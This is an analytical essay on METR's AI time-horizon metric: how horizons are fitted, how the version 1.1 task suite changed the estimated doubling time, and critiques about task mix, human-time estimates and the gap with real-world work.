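METR's best-known chart plots a time horizon instead of an averaged score. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%, according to a fitted curve. The horizons of the leading models have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and forecasters use the chart to argue about how soon AI will do long stretches of work alone. Like an averaged score, each horizon depends on the particular set of tasks METR uses, so changing the set can change the trend.

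### How METR computes a time horizon

Version 1.1 of the suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each attempt is scored automatically as a pass or a fail. METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). These people start with little knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. About 29% of the tasks have no valid timings, and for those METR uses an expert's estimate (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

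Each model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. METR then fits a logistic curve to that model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and α and β differ by model. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Its average is roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*. With that slope, a model with a 60-minute horizon has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a 4-hour one. Its 80% horizon is only about 12 minutes.

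Two numbers determine the whole curve, so results at one task length affect the estimates at other lengths. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails. The better results flatten the curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks.

METR also weights the tasks. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes about 80 families of similar tasks, each with 1 to 20 members. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 20 counts about 4.5 times as much as a family of one. This is a compromise between averaging over tasks, which would make the larger family count 20 times as much, and averaging over families, which would make the two count equally.

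METR computes the trend from the models that had the longest time horizon when they were released. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against release date, and the slope gives the doubling time.

### What new tasks do to a horizon

A curve based on human time already adjusts for one kind of change in the mix, a change in task lengths. If METR adds many long tasks, every model's average success rate drops, but the curve need not move, because it describes success at each length separately, in effect treating length as the category.

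The adjustment works only if the new tasks are as hard for AI as the old tasks of the same length, and tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for AI. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the added tasks were mostly the kind GPT-5 always succeeds on, its horizon would rise.

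Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes on one kind of task and 30 minutes on another, with a slope of 0.6 for both. If each kind makes up half the tasks at every length, the model's overall success rate is 50% at 60 minutes. If the first kind's share rises to 75% at every length, the 50% point moves to 86 minutes, although the model is the same.

This would not necessarily change the doubling time. If every model's horizon is four times as long on the first kind of task as on the second, the new mix raises every horizon by 44%, so the trend line on a logarithmic chart moves up but keeps its slope. A change of tasks alters the measured rate of progress only if it changes newer models' horizons by a different percentage than older models' horizons.

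### From version 1 to version 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced version 1 of its task suite with version 1.1, which makes it possible to see how much the tasks matter. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and left only 102 unchanged. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had them under version 1.

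The seven models below have both estimates in METR's published comparison. Horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

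The older models' horizons went down and the newer ones' went up, which made the trend steeper. For the trend since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, and for the trend since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Horizons that double every 165 days grow 4.6-fold a year, while those that double every 131 days grow 6.9-fold.

The update changed the measurements of 14 models that METR had already measured in version 1, and it added no newer models. One commentary, *METR Time Horizons*, still described the update's most relevant news as an estimate of much faster AI progress.

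The smaller set of models can't be the main reason METR's doubling time fell. An ordinary straight-line fit to the seven models in the table gives a doubling time of 174 days with the old horizons and 138 days with the new ones, the same proportional drop as in METR's own figures. Updating only the two GPT-4 estimates gives 146 days, so about three quarters of the increase in the growth rate comes from lower estimates for these two 2023 models. The rest comes from higher estimates for recent models.

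METR checked the effect of the new software by running some models on the same tasks in both systems. Three models have horizons for all four combinations, again in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

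As with scores and category weights, the split between the effects of tasks and software depends on which is changed first. Changing the tasks first raises o3's horizon by 23%, and changing the software then raises it by another 3%. Changing the software first lowers the horizon by 17%, and changing the tasks then raises it by 53%. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale attributes a 37% rise to the tasks and an 8% fall to the software. For GPT-4o, the task and software changes each lower the horizon by about a quarter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changes.

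From GPT-4o to o3, the horizon grows by about 1.2 more doublings in the new setup than in the old one. By this calculation, the new tasks account for nearly three quarters of the difference and the new software for the rest. These shares are rough because METR gives the GPT-4o horizons on the new tasks in whole minutes and results vary from run to run, but they fit METR's judgment that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes. METR tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, so the software can't explain that model's 35% drop.

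Chance is harder to rule out, because the new doubling time of 131 days is inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR warns that this is less reassuring than it looks, since the interval allows for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, while the two versions share many of theirs. METR also states that the new horizon estimates generally fall inside the old intervals, but the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 is now 3.6 minutes, below the old lower limit of 4.0.

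METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different trend. It calls this a natural consequence of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria, and thinks the better suite justifies slightly changing what the horizon measures. The comparisons above support this explanation, though they don't identify which tasks were responsible. METR has published the data for both versions, so an analyst could fit the trend to the 102 unchanged tasks alone. If the doubling time on those tasks were still about 165 days, the new and edited tasks would be the cause of the change in trend.

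METR revised the human time for 26 of the updated tasks, and for 13 of those it changed nothing else. Increasing the human time for a task that a model can solve tends to raise the model's horizon, even though the task and the model's answer are the same.

The trend since 2019 has a doubling time of 196 days in both versions, but this does not show that the task mix matters little over a longer period. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, partly because they would have needed significant changes to the program that gives a model its tools. The new long trend therefore combines old estimates for these three models with new estimates for the others. If the new tasks had lowered the three models' horizons, as they did for GPT-4, the long trend would have become steeper too.

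### Growth in different kinds of task

Fitting the trend to each kind of task separately can test whether a few kinds produce it. METR did this for the original suite in 2025 and found similar but noisier trends among very short software tasks, longer software tasks and research tasks, and among subsets chosen by length or "messiness". Messy tasks have features of real work that tidy test problems lack, such as a partly unclear goal. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. On a separate benchmark of real software problems, which used estimated human times, the doubling time was under three months.

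These results show the second strength of consistency (same direction), and the results for messiness come fairly close to showing similar size. But they all concern software and research. In July 2025 METR extended the comparison to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's self-driving software.

For most of these benchmarks, METR had each model's overall score but not its results on individual tasks, so it assumed a slope of 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce the observed average, given the task lengths. Where it had results for separate parts of a benchmark, it also estimated the slope.

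| Domain | Horizon of the best models | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured with a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |

METR found no clear slowdown in any domain, but the growth rates differ greatly. A four-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 8 in a year, while the self-driving trend multiplies it by only about 1.5. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 500-fold at the first rate and 3.5-fold at the second. Projecting a single horizon for "AI" that far ahead therefore requires choosing a mix of domains, and that choice affects the result more than anything in version 1.1.

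A benchmark that includes computer-use tasks can give a lower time horizon than one with only software tasks, but the same growth rate. Suppose a model has a 100-minute horizon on software tasks and a horizon 50 times shorter on computer use. If the benchmark has equal numbers of both kinds of task at every length, and the two success curves have equal slopes, the combined horizon is 14 minutes. If both horizons double every four months, so does the combined one. Computer use is then about two years behind software, since a factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings.

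This comparison supports only tentative conclusions. METR calls the result for any single benchmark fairly noisy and says the estimated trends are fairly sensitive to the assumed distribution of task lengths. The assumed slope can also distort estimates of growth. On LiveCodeBench, the real slope is much steeper than the assumed 0.6, so success depends more strongly on task length than that value implies. The approximate method therefore converts a high score there into a much longer horizon than the detailed results support, which makes progress look too fast.

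The choice of benchmarks may also favour fast growth. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train models on, and that people may build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. METR had almost no data on domains where horizons are short, and none on the main skills of managers or nurses.

METR also excluded domains where length does not predict difficulty. On a video benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gentle decline would put its 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video, which has little meaning. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. The rule is sensible, but it limits the finding of widespread exponential growth to domains where a horizon makes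 sense.

*WeirdML time horizons*, a LessWrong forum analysis, provides similar evidence from a different benchmark. It used a language model to estimate human times and found a doubling time of roughly five months. It also compared groups of tasks with different performance thresholds and found that AI success could differ between groups even when human times were similar. The analysis could not determine how much of this difference was real and how much came from the language model's estimates.

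A change in METR's tasks also can't explain why other measures sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found that several clearly accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warns that the speedup may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, since developers can more easily use reinforcement learning (training by reward) when they can check answers automatically. These findings give some independent support for faster progress in programming and mathematics since 2024, but not for the exact size of METR's revision.

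### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ t, where t is human time, with a flexible function f(log₂ t) that is the same for every model and never decreases as tasks get longer. Their fuller version, an item-response model, also lets tasks and task families differ in difficulty at the same human time.

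One analysis of METR's task suite found that difficulty for AI rises in a nearly straight line as tasks get longer, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that the more flexible curves were not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions had better average accuracy than a straight-line model on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

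Models in that range include the two versions of GPT-4 that contributed most to the steeper trend in version 1.1. If the straight line were correct, adding longer tasks would make their estimated horizons more precise without systematically raising or lowering them. Where the line fits badly, the estimates can depend on how many tasks the suite has at each length, which the curve is supposed to prevent.

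The flat stretch may come from a difference in task mix. The original suite combined several sets of tasks, including 66 short ones that METR wrote to fill the lower end. If typical 2-minute tasks are of a different kind from typical 30-minute tasks, and their kind is harder for AI, the difference could cancel the effect of length. METR suspects something similar on LiveCodeBench, where hard problems are probably harder in ways other than length. Nguyen and Fithian's results don't show whether task mix causes the flat stretch.

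Nguyen and Fithian also report a reason to trust the overall trend. Their model estimates each AI's ability from its results on every task. When they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart, the abilities almost matched METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996. METR's horizons therefore track general ability on the suite closely, even for models whose horizon in minutes is doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and neither method uses release dates to estimate a model's horizon.

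The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated how that uncertainty affects the horizons and the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its average, raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

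The doubling time is steadier because an error that multiplies every human time by the same number shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make long tasks look too short. Suppose METR's time for an 8-hour task should be 16 hours, while its time for a 5-minute task is correct. The two tasks would then be 7.6 doublings apart instead of 6.6. If the error grew evenly between those lengths, a doubling time of 131 days would fall to 114.

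This matters more for recent models. In version 1.1, METR measured human times for 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 have only estimated times. In version 1, it measured 6 of 14.

### Longer tasks

The estimates become less certain as models approach the upper end of the suite. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the times humans need for them are often guesses. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

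A few tasks can strongly influence the horizon well before that point. *How to game the METR plot* objects that METR's data had only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long, the range that contained the best models' horizons in 2025, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A developer could therefore train on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to, and lengthen its model's horizon. If those 14 tasks alone determined the horizon, solving one more of them would raise it by about 40% at a slope of 0.6, but the other tasks in the suite make the effect smaller.

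A reader of that post replied that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of data and similar trends in other datasets, not just on those 14 tasks. This answers the claim that the whole trend could be an accident of those tasks, but it is less helpful for comparing two recent models or deciding whether growth has sped up in the past year.

METR extended the suite again in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that models' AI research and development abilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. A doubling time from the extended suite would not be directly comparable with the 131 days from version 1.1, since the earlier revision lowered the doubling time by 34 days without adding any newer models. Measuring an acceleration would require estimating the doubling time in both periods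 on the same tasks.

The longer tasks also extend the curve into a range where nobody has tested its shape. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond the roughly 30 hours that the older suite covered. If difficulty were flat between, say, 50 and 500 hours, a small improvement could add three doublings to a model's horizon. Plotting difficulty against human time for the new tasks would show whether there is such a flat stretch.

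The added tasks differ from the earlier ones in kind as well as length. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, some are more open-ended and depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

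These results fit Epoch AI's warning about tasks that are hard to check. They are evidence about the current level of ability, but it will take several generations of models to show how fast ability on such tasks is growing. A suite's measured horizon also depends heavily on its share of judgment tasks. If METR scored them on the same scale as programming tasks and gave them half the weight, horizons would be much shorter, and the trend would depend increasingly on how fast each group improved. Separate trends for the two groups would be more informative than a combined one. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations but said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

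### METR's tasks and real work

The most common criticism of METR's time-horizon chart is that its tasks are unlike real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* lists "task unrealism" as its first complaint. It adds that horizons at 80% reliability are much shorter than those at 50%, though they grow at a similar rate, and that people read too much into both.

METR agrees with much of this. In the explanations accompanying its chart, METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which often involves other people and has no automatic test of success. In follow-up research, it found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR also says an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work, because the employee knows the project and METR's human testers did not.

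METR and its critics mostly agree that horizons on real work are shorter than those METR measures, but they disagree about how much this matters for the trend. If the two differ by a constant factor, forecast dates move later but the growth rate stays the same. For example, if real horizons are 10 times shorter, they reach any given length 3.3 doublings later, which is about two years at the original rate of seven months per doubling, or about 14 months at 131 days per doubling. If the gap is growing, the chart also overstates the rate of progress on real work.

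In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the gap between METR's time horizons and those for companies' internal work is large and growing. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use on their own staff's work. For the same models at 80% reliability, he finds that horizons derived from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on September 1, 2026, he extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours from METR's chart. The corresponding internal estimates are about 12 minutes for OpenAI (133 times shorter) and 9 minutes for Google (177 times shorter).

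A different kind of work could produce a 33-fold gap, since METR itself found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use than for software. The gap therefore doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks. But Naam's comparison makes METR's horizons very hard to defend as a direct estimate of how long AI can work unaided inside a company.

The exact ratios are less certain. Naam estimated the long horizons in the comparison from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR measurements, and the result of 26.7 hours is well above the 16 hours at which METR considered its older suite unreliable. The internal figures also cover only tasks that employees chose to give to AI, and the companies defined success themselves. Naam responds to readers who suggested that some of those tasks may be impossible, which would lower the success rate at every length however good the model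 was.

Selection could also make the internal horizon too long for the company's work as a whole, if employees avoid giving AI tasks they expect it to fail. The internal data are closer to real use than METR's suite, but they do not come from a fixed or random set of tasks.

Naam's claim about growth is more serious for METR's trend. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The version 1.1 trend implies that the horizon should roughly double in four months. One missing doubling over such a short period is weak evidence of a lower long-run rate, especially when the task mix was not held fixed. If OpenAI's staff made more complex requests as the models improved, as Cursor's developers did, and the new tasks were harder for AI than older ones of equal length, the internal horizon could have stayed almost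 level. Running the June and October models on the same sample of internal tasks would show whether that happened.
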